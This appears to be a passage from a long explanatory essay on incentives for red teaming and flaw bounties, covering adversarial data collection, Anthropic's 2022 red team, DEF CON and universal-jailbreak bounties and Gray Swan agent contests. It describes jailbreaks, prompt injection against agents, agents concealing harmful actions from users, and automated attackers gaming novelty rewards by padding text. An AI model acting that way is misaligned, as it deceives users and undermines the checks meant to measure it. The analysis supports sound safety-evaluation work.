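*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used a similar bonus to collect examples of faulty reasoning about text. Each worker received a short passage and one of three verdicts: definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The worker wrote a statement that deserved this verdict, given the passage, and tried to make the model choose a different one. Workers earned the bonus only if the model got it wrong and other people agreed with the assigned verdict. Two people checked each claimed success, and a third settled any disagreement.

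| Round | Model disagreed with the writer | Confirmed model errors | Claimed successes that failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% of statements | 18.3% of statements | 38% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% |
| All | 18.5% | 9.5% | 49% |

Nearly half of the claimed successes were false or too doubtful to confirm. That share rose after the first round because Nie and colleagues used a stronger model in each round, so confirmed errors fell much further than unconfirmed claims. Unconfirmed claims fell from about 11 per 100 statements to about 9, so the rise was not due to writers becoming careless.

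If a writer attaches the wrong verdict to a statement and the model judges it correctly, their disagreement looks like a mistake by the model. Suppose honest writers attach the wrong verdict to 10% of their statements, and the model judges 90% of statements correctly. In about 9% of cases the model misjudges a statement that the writer got right, and in another 9% it correctly disagrees with the writer. Half of the writers' claimed successes are then false.

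A later experiment gives some idea of how much the bonus adds to the rejection rate. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, collected 11,000 statements from each of three groups. Checkers rejected 30% of the statements from the group with no model to fool and no bonus to earn, and 35% to 37% from the two groups that earned a bonus each time they were confirmed to have fooled a model. Most of the rejections would probably have happened without a bonus, and some of the extra ones may have been hard statements on which sensible people disagree.

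Fooling the model can also save a worker time. In Nie and colleagues' task, workers could stop as soon as the model made a mistake, but otherwise had to keep trying, up to ten times in the later rounds. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) used a similar rule for questions about pictures. Even without a bonus, such a rule gives people a reason to reuse whatever fooled the model last time.

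### Anthropic's red team of 2022

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 people in the United States to try to get Anthropic's chatbots to say harmful things, and their pay didn't depend on whether they succeeded. Of these, 307 came through Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The other 17 came through Upwork, a freelancing site, and earned $20 an hour.

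At every turn the chatbot offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. These choices trained a reward model to score how harmless an answer was. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

The project produced 38,961 attacks, and about 50 people wrote about 80% of them. Those people averaged roughly 620 attacks each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. Some workers sent almost the same request repeatedly, changing only a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues blamed the way Mechanical Turk rewards people for completing more tasks in less time.

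It is unclear how many conversations came from templates, and a prolific worker may have had many different ideas. When the researchers adjusted for who had carried out each attack, their main conclusions about which chatbots were hardest to break held up. But the dataset still missed whole types of harm. It contained no attacks involving computer code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found a successful type of attack that appeared nowhere in the data.

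Three reviewers then judged each of 1,000 conversations, and they often disagreed about what counted as success. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the five-point scale, kappa was 0.32 for the reviewers and the original worker together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker.

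Workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. If reviewers judged the same share successful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two reviewers disagreed on one conversation in five. If Anthropic had paid per success, many payments would have depended on who reviewed the conversation. Workers would have had good reason to provoke crude insults that every reviewer would count as successes, rather than subtle harms such as misleading advice.

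Online safety specialists had advised Ganguli and colleagues to pay workers for their time and avoid quotas, mainly because quotas add to the stress of reading disturbing material. The researchers followed this advice for the reviewers, whom they hired through Upwork.

### One weakness, counted many times

Suppose a model has two weaknesses, one shallow and one deep, and the developer pays $2 for each confirmed failure. A worker can trigger the shallow weakness every four minutes but needs an hour to trigger the deep one, so the worker can earn $30 an hour from the shallow weakness and $2 an hour from the deep one. In 100 hours, a worker who wants to earn as much as possible submits 1,500 examples of the shallow weakness and none of the deep one. Even a worker who divides the time equally submits 750 and 50, so the shallow weakness makes up 94% of the data.

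Suppose ordinary users run into the shallow weakness once in 100,000 conversations and the deep one once in 1,000. The deep weakness is then 100 times as common as the shallow one in real use, but it is rare or absent in the data.

Common measures of efficiency can hide this problem. *Models in the Loop* (2021), where workers earned a bonus for each confirmed success, compared ways of collecting questions partly by the time each success took. By that measure, a project that found only the shallow weakness would look 15 times as good as one that found only the deep weakness.

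The developer could pay $30 for the deep weakness, but would have to know that it existed. It could also halve the bonus each time someone reports the same weakness again. After four reports of a shallow weakness, the next would earn 12.5 cents, or less than $1.90 an hour, and the worker would earn more by looking for the deep one. But someone would have to decide which reports describe the same weakness, and workers would earn more by making old failures look new.

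*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment that found this kind of narrowing. It used the interface of *Dynabench* (2021), a public platform where people write test examples against current models. Workers earned 75 cents for writing five questions about a Wikipedia passage. Those assigned to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. The table shows the first word of the questions in samples of 1,130, where the model to fool was BERT, a 2018 language model.

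| First word | No model to fool | Trying to fool BERT, all questions | Trying to fool BERT, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 37% | 44% | 52% |
| Who | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| When | 13% | 9% | 4% |

BERT was probably good at finding names and dates, and workers who noticed this stopped asking for them, which explains the difference between the first two columns. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model narrowed the data again, because the remaining questions about dates seldom did. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit, so that they start from a wider range of subjects. *Dynatask* (2022) mentions another Dynabench project that added prompts to its interface to encourage natural and varied examples.

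### Whether the data make models better

Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on their questions and tested them on 12 sets of questions from other sources. BERT did significantly better on nine of the sets after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions written to fool it, and the gap was more than ten percentage points on six. On a biomedical test, BERT gave exactly the right answer 35% of the time after training on ordinary questions and 24% after training on questions that had fooled it. Training on questions written to fool a model usually helped only with other questions people had written for that purpose.

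Models also tended to do better when trained on a random selection of the workers' attempts than when trained on the successes alone. A developer who pays for successes should therefore keep the failed attempts too, because they cost nothing extra and preserve some of the variety that the bonus removes.

Nie and colleagues got similar results on tests that resembled their own data. Training on all three rounds raised BERT's accuracy on their new test from 20% to 51% but slightly lowered its scores on two older tests. Another model, RoBERTa, improved on the new test without scoring lower on the older ones.

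The best evidence in favour of such bonuses comes from Wallace and colleagues, who collected statements over 20 rounds. One group tried to fool a model that stayed the same, while another tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round on everything the group had written. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements, written with no model to fool, produced the most accurate model. By the end, the model trained on the second group's statements made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, on a test that experts had written without trying to fool a model. The second group's statements were also more varied in wording and grammar.

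So a bonus per success doesn't necessarily make data repetitive. Once retraining fixes a weakness, workers can no longer earn bonuses by exploiting it, which has much the same effect as paying less for repeats. But retraining can't fully explain the result, because fooling the unchanged model also produced better data than ordinary writing did. The experiment covered only ten short passages, with a new round about every day. If a developer retrained only every few months, workers would have much longer to profit from the same weakness.

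### Assigned targets and paid time

An employer can also decide in advance what people should look for. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) warn that red teamers with open instructions tend to return to familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewards for obvious harms can make this worse. They gave each of their 225 red teamers a rule to make the model break, a type of use to imitate and sometimes a demographic group to target. They paid everyone for their time, so that nobody had a reason to rush.

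Weidinger and colleagues then sampled their 8,360 conversations, Anthropic's data, and real conversations in which users had flagged a fault, and grouped each sample by subject. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Subject | Anthropic's red team | STAR | Faults flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 25% | 2% |
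| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | under 0.1% | 0% | 13% |

Assigned targets clearly changed what people found. The three largest of the 20 subjects made up 56% of the STAR sample and 52% of Anthropic's, so by this measure the targets did not make the data less concentrated. They moved the concentration to the subjects the researchers cared about, which is useful if those are the right subjects.

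Neither red team found a mix of faults similar to the one users flagged, partly because the red teams were looking for harm, while a user may flag bad code or a useless recommendation. The systems also differed. Still, a developer needs to sample ordinary use to know how often a model fails in it.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, with incentives ranging from fixed payments and prizes to appeals to help make AI safer. They conclude that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal, so coverage is a design decision. In their simulations, AI attackers succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when the instructions defined the harm explicitly, though people may respond differently.

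### Keeping people looking

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they reveal. The wage pays them for long searches even if they find nothing, and the bonus gives them a reason to keep trying. The paper also notes that red teamers may get bored and stop looking for new attacks. The scheme hasn't been tested against other pay rules, but it should reduce the incentive to look for shallow weaknesses if repeated failures add little to the measured risk.

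Red teaming can also be distressing. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), many red teamers work from contract to contract without mental health benefits from an employer. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes small teams whose employers gave little recognition to the strain of reading harmful material. One woman said managers had gradually replaced the men who tested pornographic content with women. If every failure earns the same bonus, people have two reasons to avoid a subject that is both upsetting and slow to explore.

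People who know the most about a harm may also suffer the most from looking for it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that people who are targets of stereotypes should work as experts rather than as interchangeable crowdworkers hired to enlarge a sample. Paying them for their time would fit that role better than paying them for each offensive answer they get.

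### Automated attackers repeat themselves too

Developers now also train AI models to carry out attacks. These attackers don't get tired or worry about rent, yet rewarding them for each success has a similar effect. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, had a model write 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then favoured attacks that did better than the average of their group:

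advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success gets the same advantage even if it repeats an old attack, and a new idea that narrowly fails still gets about −0.6.

Tava measured variety by how far apart the attacks were in meaning. After 12 training updates, the attacker kept 50% of its original variety against an unchanging target and 89% when the target also learned from the attacks. This resembles Wallace and colleagues' result with human writers, but updating the target only delayed the narrowing. Successful attacks were also less varied than all attempts, as in the questions that Kaushik and colleagues collected. Tava ran each condition only once, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

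The obvious remedy is to reward novelty as well. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several methods that do this, but an attacker can learn to look original without finding anything new. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the attacker made its attacks seem more varied by adding arbitrary text. The researchers responded by penalizing length and by multiplying the scores for success and novelty instead of adding them. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an exact repeat of a successful attack gets half the maximum reward when the scores are added and none when they are multiplied.

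*PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers could satisfy a novelty term by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped improving. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a novelty term led to more varied successes and better results on unfamiliar tasks, but slightly worse results on familiar ones. With other settings, the term made training collapse.

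Paying people for novelty carries the same risk. *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (2023) describes a method that keeps only the paraphrases furthest from the average of everything collected. Workers who knew about such a rule could get their sentences accepted by writing strangely. Google's bug bounty avoids some of this problem by grouping reports by their underlying cause, but the cause of a language model's failure is much harder to identify than a faulty line of code. Often the only way for the developer to tell whether two failures share a cause is to train the model to avoid one and see whether the other disappears.

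## Public bounties for flaws in AI models

AI developers also invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay for the reports they accept. The idea comes from software bug bounties. Repeating the same steps usually reproduces a software flaw, but an AI model may answer the same question safely nine times and harmfully the tenth. Organisers therefore have to decide how much evidence they need before they count a bad answer as a flaw.

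### Two days of reports at DEF CON

In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas took part in a bounty for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They sent in 200 reports over two days, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' point of view.

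Participants could earn money only if their report showed the system doing something that its documentation ruled out. The organisers made this easier by writing deliberately ambitious documentation, which claimed that OLMo supported all common uses and that a filter called WildGuard prevented harmful ones. The judges asked whether the reported problem mattered, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation.

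Most participants tried to get past the filter, and many reported a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The judges sent most reports back after a quick first look. These reports usually gave one more example of a known kind of failure, without showing that the system failed systematically.

This frustrated participants, so during the first day the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. The $50 payments brought in many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, because people could mass-produce them. By the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

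The small payments did some good, however. One security engineer began with single prompts, complained when the rules changed, and then learned to build systematic cases. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, though they also spent a lot of time helping him.

Each report was a small scientific argument that took time to check properly. At an hour each, 200 reports would have taken ten judges 20 hours apiece. Checking some required a lawyer, or someone who could tell whether a chemical formula was dangerous. Others had no clear answer, because the harm depended on why the user was asking or on the laws of a particular country.

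Many of the reports also reflected one system setting. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the request. The judges discovered this only while processing the reports.

### How many trials a claimed rate needs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a claim that a model has a flaw is normally a claim about a rate, namely that it fails on some kind of request more often than its developer says. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent trials is

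1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a developer says that its filter misses 1% of harmful requests. Even if that is true, someone who tries 100 of them will probably find a failure to report. Several failures are much better evidence:

| Failures in 100 trials | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 2% |

Four failures would be good evidence against the developer's figure, provided the tester chose the 100 requests fairly and before seeing any results. But a bounty has many people searching at once. If all 495 participants at DEF CON had run this test on a filter that really missed 1%, about nine of them would have seen four or more failures by luck, and those nine would have had something to report. Judges can guard against this by repeating the test with new requests, since a lucky result would recur only about one time in 50.

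Reviewers also need to see the trials in which the model didn't fail. At DEF CON, software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the safe answers. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data.

The number of trials needed depends on how far the true rate is from the claimed one. If the filter really missed 5% of harmful requests, 100 trials would produce four or more failures about 74% of the time. If it missed 2%, that would happen only 14% of the time. A tester would then need roughly 900 trials for an 80% chance of showing that the rate was above 1%. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure. For a rate below 0.1%, the number rises to 2,995.

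A single example of a flaw disproves a developer's claim that it never happens, and one example may also be enough to matter if a single answer could do enormous harm. Otherwise, it shows only that the flaw sometimes occurs, which few people doubted.

An attack selected because it succeeded once also tends to look more reliable than it is. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran attacks that had succeeded in a public contest, using the same models. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many did not.

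### Prizes for beating every question

Some of the largest prizes avoid arguments over single prompts by requiring a universal jailbreak, one method that works on a whole set of questions. Anthropic and OpenAI use this rule mainly for questions about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most likely to enable real-world harm, because someone building a weapon would need answers to many questions.

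In its first bounty of this kind, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. An invitation-only follow-up in 2025 tested Anthropic's filters before their release. OpenAI set out the terms of its own bounties in *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, it turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the main prize (OpenAI, 2026).

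| Bounty | What has to work | Main prize | Lesser prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first bounty | One method on ten questions | $15,000 | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | One prompt on ten questions | $25,000 to the first | $10,000 to the first team to clear all ten with several prompts; others at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | One prompt on five questions | $25,000 to the first | At OpenAI's discretion |
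| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards (July 2026) | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |

This rule makes judging fairly simple, and nobody can earn money by submitting fifty versions of one trick. It is also very hard to satisfy. Suppose a method gets an answer to each question 80% of the time, and the questions are independent. A single run then gets answers to all five of five questions 33% of the time, and to all ten of ten questions 11% of the time. For a method that works half the time, those figures fall to 3% and 0.1%. In practice, a method that works on one question will often work on similar ones, and entrants may be able to try again, so their real chances are better than these figures suggest.

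A method that gets four answers out of five might be enough for a capable attacker, but under the current terms, whoever finds it can't know whether OpenAI will pay for it. The $10,000 prize for several prompts gave people a clearer reason to report such methods, but OpenAI did not list it for GPT-5.5. Paying only the first winner also removes the reward for finding a second method, even if it exploits a different weakness. A developer that records every attempt can still study the near misses, but people will spend less time producing them if they expect no reward.

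### What an unclaimed prize shows

Nobody won Anthropic's first bounty, which offered $15,000, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic said 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, an average of about 16 hours each. If one of them had won, the prize would have come to about $5 for each hour the group worked.

If every hour of effort were equally likely to succeed, 3,000 hours without a success would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, ten people working full time for two and a half weeks would still have a better than even chance of breaking the filter. But an hour from an expert may be worth a hundred from someone who is curious, and a state or a criminal group could spend far more than 16 hours per person.

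In February 2025 Anthropic ran a second test, opening a demonstration version of the system to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with it. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal one, and the other two needed several separate jailbreaks.

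The two tests used different versions of the system and different rules, so the larger number of entrants may not explain the change. But the second test soon showed that outsiders could beat this kind of filter, so the first result was not proof that they couldn't. If Anthropic had counted only universal jailbreaks in the second test, it would not have rewarded two of the four successful teams.

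The size of the prize can also affect which flaws people look for. OpenAI's separate bounty for ordinary security flaws now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times the prize for a universal jailbreak. The two bounties call for different skills, but someone with both sets of skills would have good reason to work on the security flaws.

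Whether a prize goes unclaimed also depends on who was allowed to try. OpenAI sensibly selects applicants for its biology bounty, because a winning entry would contain dangerous answers, but the result then reflects only what that group could do. When OpenAI doubled the prize, it did not say whether anyone had won the earlier ones, so outsiders can't tell whether those prizes attracted too few people or good people who failed.

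Finally, a bounty can go unclaimed because the filter blocks too much. If a filter refused every question about biology, nobody would win the prize, but the filter would be useless to a student. A developer that reports an unclaimed prize should therefore also report how often the filter refused harmless questions.

### A bounty for flaws that work half the time

OpenAI (2026) announced a wider safety bounty in March that covers harm from AI agents, leaks of the company's confidential information and ways around its account controls. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private bounties like the one for biology. It also excludes answers that break the content rules without doing demonstrable harm, such as rude language. The announcement did not list payments.

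Under OpenAI's bounty, a report that text planted by an attacker can hijack someone's agent qualifies only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This addresses lucky single examples, but OpenAI did not specify a number of trials, which greatly affects the result. With ten trials, an attack that really works 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of reaching five successes, while one that works exactly half the time has a 38% chance of falling short. With a hundred trials, the weaker attack would almost never qualify, but the stronger one would still have only about an even chance.

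The requirement also excludes attacks that matter at scale. If 1,000 agents read the planted text, an attack that works 5% of the time would hijack about 50 of them. OpenAI presumably wants reports that its staff can reproduce quickly, and they would need about 60 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing such an attack work once. A bounty's threshold could instead be based on the success rate multiplied by the number of people an attack could reach, although researchers could easily exaggerate the number of people.

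Flaws outside the listed categories may still earn a reward if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI can take a discrete step to fix them. These conditions suit a broken permission check much better than a tendency to give overconfident medical advice, because fixing that tendency might require retraining the model.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI had paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities through its security bounty between April 2023 and the launch of the safety bounty. No comparable figure exists yet for safety flaws.

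### Competitions that pay for many successes

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. Unlike the universal jailbreak bounties, these pay for large numbers of successes. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out the rules for a contest in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. The UK government's AI Security Institute and three AI developers paid for the prizes.

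Half of the money, $86,000, went to the people who broke the most combinations of model and forbidden behaviour. Each person could score only once per combination, so repeating a success earned nothing. Another $45,000 came in pools that Gray Swan divided among all the successes, and $25,800 went to people who were the first to break a model on every behaviour released that week. A further $5,000 was set aside for newcomers. The last $10,000 was for cases where a model refused a harmless request, which gave at least some people a reason to look for excessive caution.

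Dividing a fixed pool of prize money limits sponsors' costs, just as Weibo's prizes for its most active supervisors limited its own. According to Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents and succeeded 62,000 times, which comes to less than $3 per success.

Counting by combination still rewards people for reusing one method across many models. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later contest with a $40,000 prize pool, in which one participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Reuse on this scale seems to have been unusual, since the five groups of near-copies that spanned several scenarios made up only 4% of a sample of 2,679 successes. However, the sample included at most nine successes from each combination, and people may have reworded their attacks enough to escape the search for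 copies.

These contests can handle so many entries because software does most of the judging. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, one program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios an AI model then judged whether the agent's reply had hidden this from the user. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for a verdict, and 13% of those submitted succeeded. That is close to curl's confirmation rate in its better years, but rejecting the rest took almost no human time. In the 2025 contest, people could also appeal to human judges from the British and American institutes. However, instant verdicts let entrants learn what the AI judge will accept, including attempts it should reject.

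All 13 models failed at least once. The attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. These rates are a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the attackers could read the preceding conversation, knew exactly which action to aim for, and chose which models to attack.

The contests have since become regular and larger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the next round, which began in October, had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn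 that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The prizes may have to grow to keep people interested.

### Flaws that few people look for

The best argument for open bounties is that a fixed set of test questions cannot adapt as real attackers do. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, makes this case and adds that contests reveal differences between models that users might want to know about. Outsiders also try things that a company's own staff would not think of. They are cheap, at a few dollars per success, partly because many of them earn little or nothing.

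The main objection is that a contest attracts people who enjoy breaking in. McGregor and colleagues suspect they could judge every report partly because the DEF CON hackers had such similar backgrounds. Their most instructive report on ordinary use came from someone with a different background, a policy researcher who had experience testing neural networks. The researcher noticed that OLMo's documentation could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed without a jailbreak that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes invented things. The danger was real, since lawyers had already filed court briefs citing cases that chatbots had made up.

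The organisers responded by changing the documentation to rule out legal advice. The change warns careful users, but the model still gave the same answers. If a bounty defines a flaw as a failure to do what the documentation claims, a developer can fix flaws by claiming less, and a developer that claims very little from the start will have few flaws to pay for.

Harm to particular groups is another gap. Some organisations have run bias bounties, which pay outsiders to report AI-related biases. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) surveys them and describes the idea as new; Twitter held an early one. Bias is especially hard to prove with examples because it is usually a difference between two rates. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests written in one dialect and 8% of those in another. A tester would need about 1,050 requests in each dialect for an 80% chance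 of detecting the difference. A $50 payment for a striking example would attract screenshots, but few people would send that many requests for it.

The public can't safely test for some flaws. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the reason, so a tester who gets a model to produce some may have broken the law by collecting the evidence. Employers and child-protection bodies are better placed to test for this than entrants in a public contest.

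### Secrecy and shared reports

People who enter OpenAI's biology bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement that, according to NeuronFeed, covers their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company. Keeping a working method secret is reasonable when it unlocks information about weapons, but an agreement this broad also prevents entrants from revealing how hard they tried, how close they came or whether the company fixed what they found. Anthropic published the number of participants and hours for its first bounty without revealing anything useful to an attacker, and OpenAI could do the same.

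Secrecy also matters because models from different companies share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models tested. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the British and American institutes the complete data. A developer therefore doesn't automatically receive an attack that people tried only on a competitor's closed model, even though that attack may well work on the developer's models too.

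In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that flaw reports should be shared between companies, building on their 2025 argument that reporting is too fragmented. They compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Eight coordinated with other organisations, nine allowed public disclosure and only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to work out where to report it, then fill in a different form for each company.

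A common form can send one report to several developers and public databases. It collects details that developers said they needed, such as which version of a model the person used and whether they reached it through a website or another company's product. Sharing is optional, and people can download their report and handle it themselves.

A shared form for reporting flaws to several AI companies would help people report real flaws, but it would also lower the cost of sending bad reports. If a report costs $50 to prepare and goes to five companies, the cost per company is $10, and all five may have to check it. The companies would gain most if one of them, or a neutral body, did the first check for everyone. Bounties complicate this, because a company that pays for a report may want to keep it private, and a finder who hopes to be paid by several companies has a reason to approach them one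 at a time.

### Entries made by AI

Given what happened to curl and to Google's open-source bounty, organizers of bounties for AI flaws should expect many AI-written reports, though there is still little published evidence. In *Solving the “Breaking the Prompt” DEF CON AI CTF* (Ben Simon, 2026), the security company Adversa describes how its AI agent cleared all five stages of a contest that involved talking chatbots into giving up secret codes. Adversa is describing its own product, but a code is either right or wrong, so the success is easy to believe. It shows that AI can win some contests of this kind, but this contest awarded points instead of money, and the account doesn't show how many entries to paid bounties come from AI.

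The damage will probably depend on how a program checks submissions. A contest with automatic judging can reject a million useless attempts with little effort. A panel that reads written arguments, as at DEF CON, would be in the same position as curl's maintainers in 2025. McGregor and colleagues recommend filtering people by their record, as software platforms do, and they would have barred those whose claims contradicted their data.

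Gray Swan banned automated tools in its 2025 contest to keep it fair. Such a ban makes it harder to mass-produce entries, but it also makes it tedious to run the hundreds of trials needed to support a claim about how often a flaw occurs. For this reason, McGregor and colleagues wanted participants to have better tools. An organiser could allow automation but limit how many reports each person may submit, so that people use it to test one claim thoroughly.

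## Pay rules that reward accuracy

Making part of people's pay depend on accuracy can give them a reason to get each report right, which a limit on the number of reports does not. To measure accuracy, the employer has to compare each report with a known answer, an expert's verdict, the same person's earlier answer or other people's answers. People will try to match whichever standard the employer uses, even where it is wrong.

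### Bonuses for good work

Ho and colleagues asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk to proofread an article in which the researchers had planted 20 typos. The base payment was 50 cents. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found, while others got the extra dollar regardless. Both groups found about 1.3 more typos on average than people with no bonus. The conditional bonus cost less, with total pay averaging 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

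A bonus of five cents made little difference. Across bonuses from nothing to a dollar, each additional dollar was associated with finding about 1.4 more typos. Targets of finding 25% and 75% of the typos worked about equally well, but a target of 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some people gave up. Workers with a target of five typos found 1.9 fewer than workers with a target of 25%, although the two targets were equal because there were 20 typos. Workers didn't know the total, so those with the percentage target may have kept looking to be safe.

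Earlier research may have been discouraging because the bonuses were small. Shaw and colleagues (2011) compared 14 incentive schemes and found little variation in quality, but Ho and colleagues point out that the accuracy bonuses in that study added only three cents to a 30-cent payment. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) reports that two of the 14 schemes did produce better work. In both, a worker's pay depended on other workers' answers.

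In Yin and colleagues' own experiment, only changes in the bonus affected quality, but every worker was offered one. The smallest bonus was 4 cents for spotting all five differences between two pictures. That was four times the basic payment, so it may have been enough to make people try hard. Cuts had a larger effect than rises. When the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 between two tasks, the number of differences people found dropped by about 0.75 relative to people who stayed at 32 cents. A rise from 4 cents to 32 increased it by only 0.3 relative to people who stayed at 4. These results exclude workers who could not say afterwards whether the bonus had changed.

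Accuracy bonuses also don't help with every kind of work. Ho and colleagues found that they improved proofreading and picture comparison but had little or no effect on transcribing handwriting or heavily accented speech. In the two tasks where bonuses helped, people who spent longer did better. Each additional minute of proofreading, for example, was associated with finding 0.42 more typos. In the other two, time and quality were unrelated. Workers already read 95% of the handwriting correctly, and they seem to have reached the limit of their ability with the speech. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest a small flat-rate trial to check whether slower workers do better. In a trial with AI answers, raters might well find more false claims when they take longer, but a bonus can't help them spot a wrong drug dose if they don't know the right one.

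The proofreading bonus would also need to change before anyone used it for flags. It counted the typos people found and deducted nothing for correct words they marked as wrong, so it rewarded recall but not precision.

### Random audits and what a worker can lose

A company that pays for flags can check a random sample and penalize the false ones. Suppose it pays b for each flag, audits a share a of them and charges a penalty P for each false flag it finds, where P includes the lost payment. A flag that the worker knows to be false then pays only if

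b > aP.

At 20 cents per flag and a $10 penalty, the two sides are equal when the company audits 2% of flags. This looks cheap, but 2% deters only people who are certain that a flag is false. If the worker thinks the flag has a probability p of being right, it pays when

p > 1 − b/(aP),

leaving aside the effort of making it. Heavier auditing raises this threshold quickly:

| Share of flags audited | Average gain from a knowingly false flag | How sure a worker must be before a flag pays |
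|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.00 | 0% |
| 3% | −$0.10 | 33% |
| 4% | −$0.20 | 50% |
| 10% | −$0.80 | 80% |
| 20% | −$1.80 | 90% |

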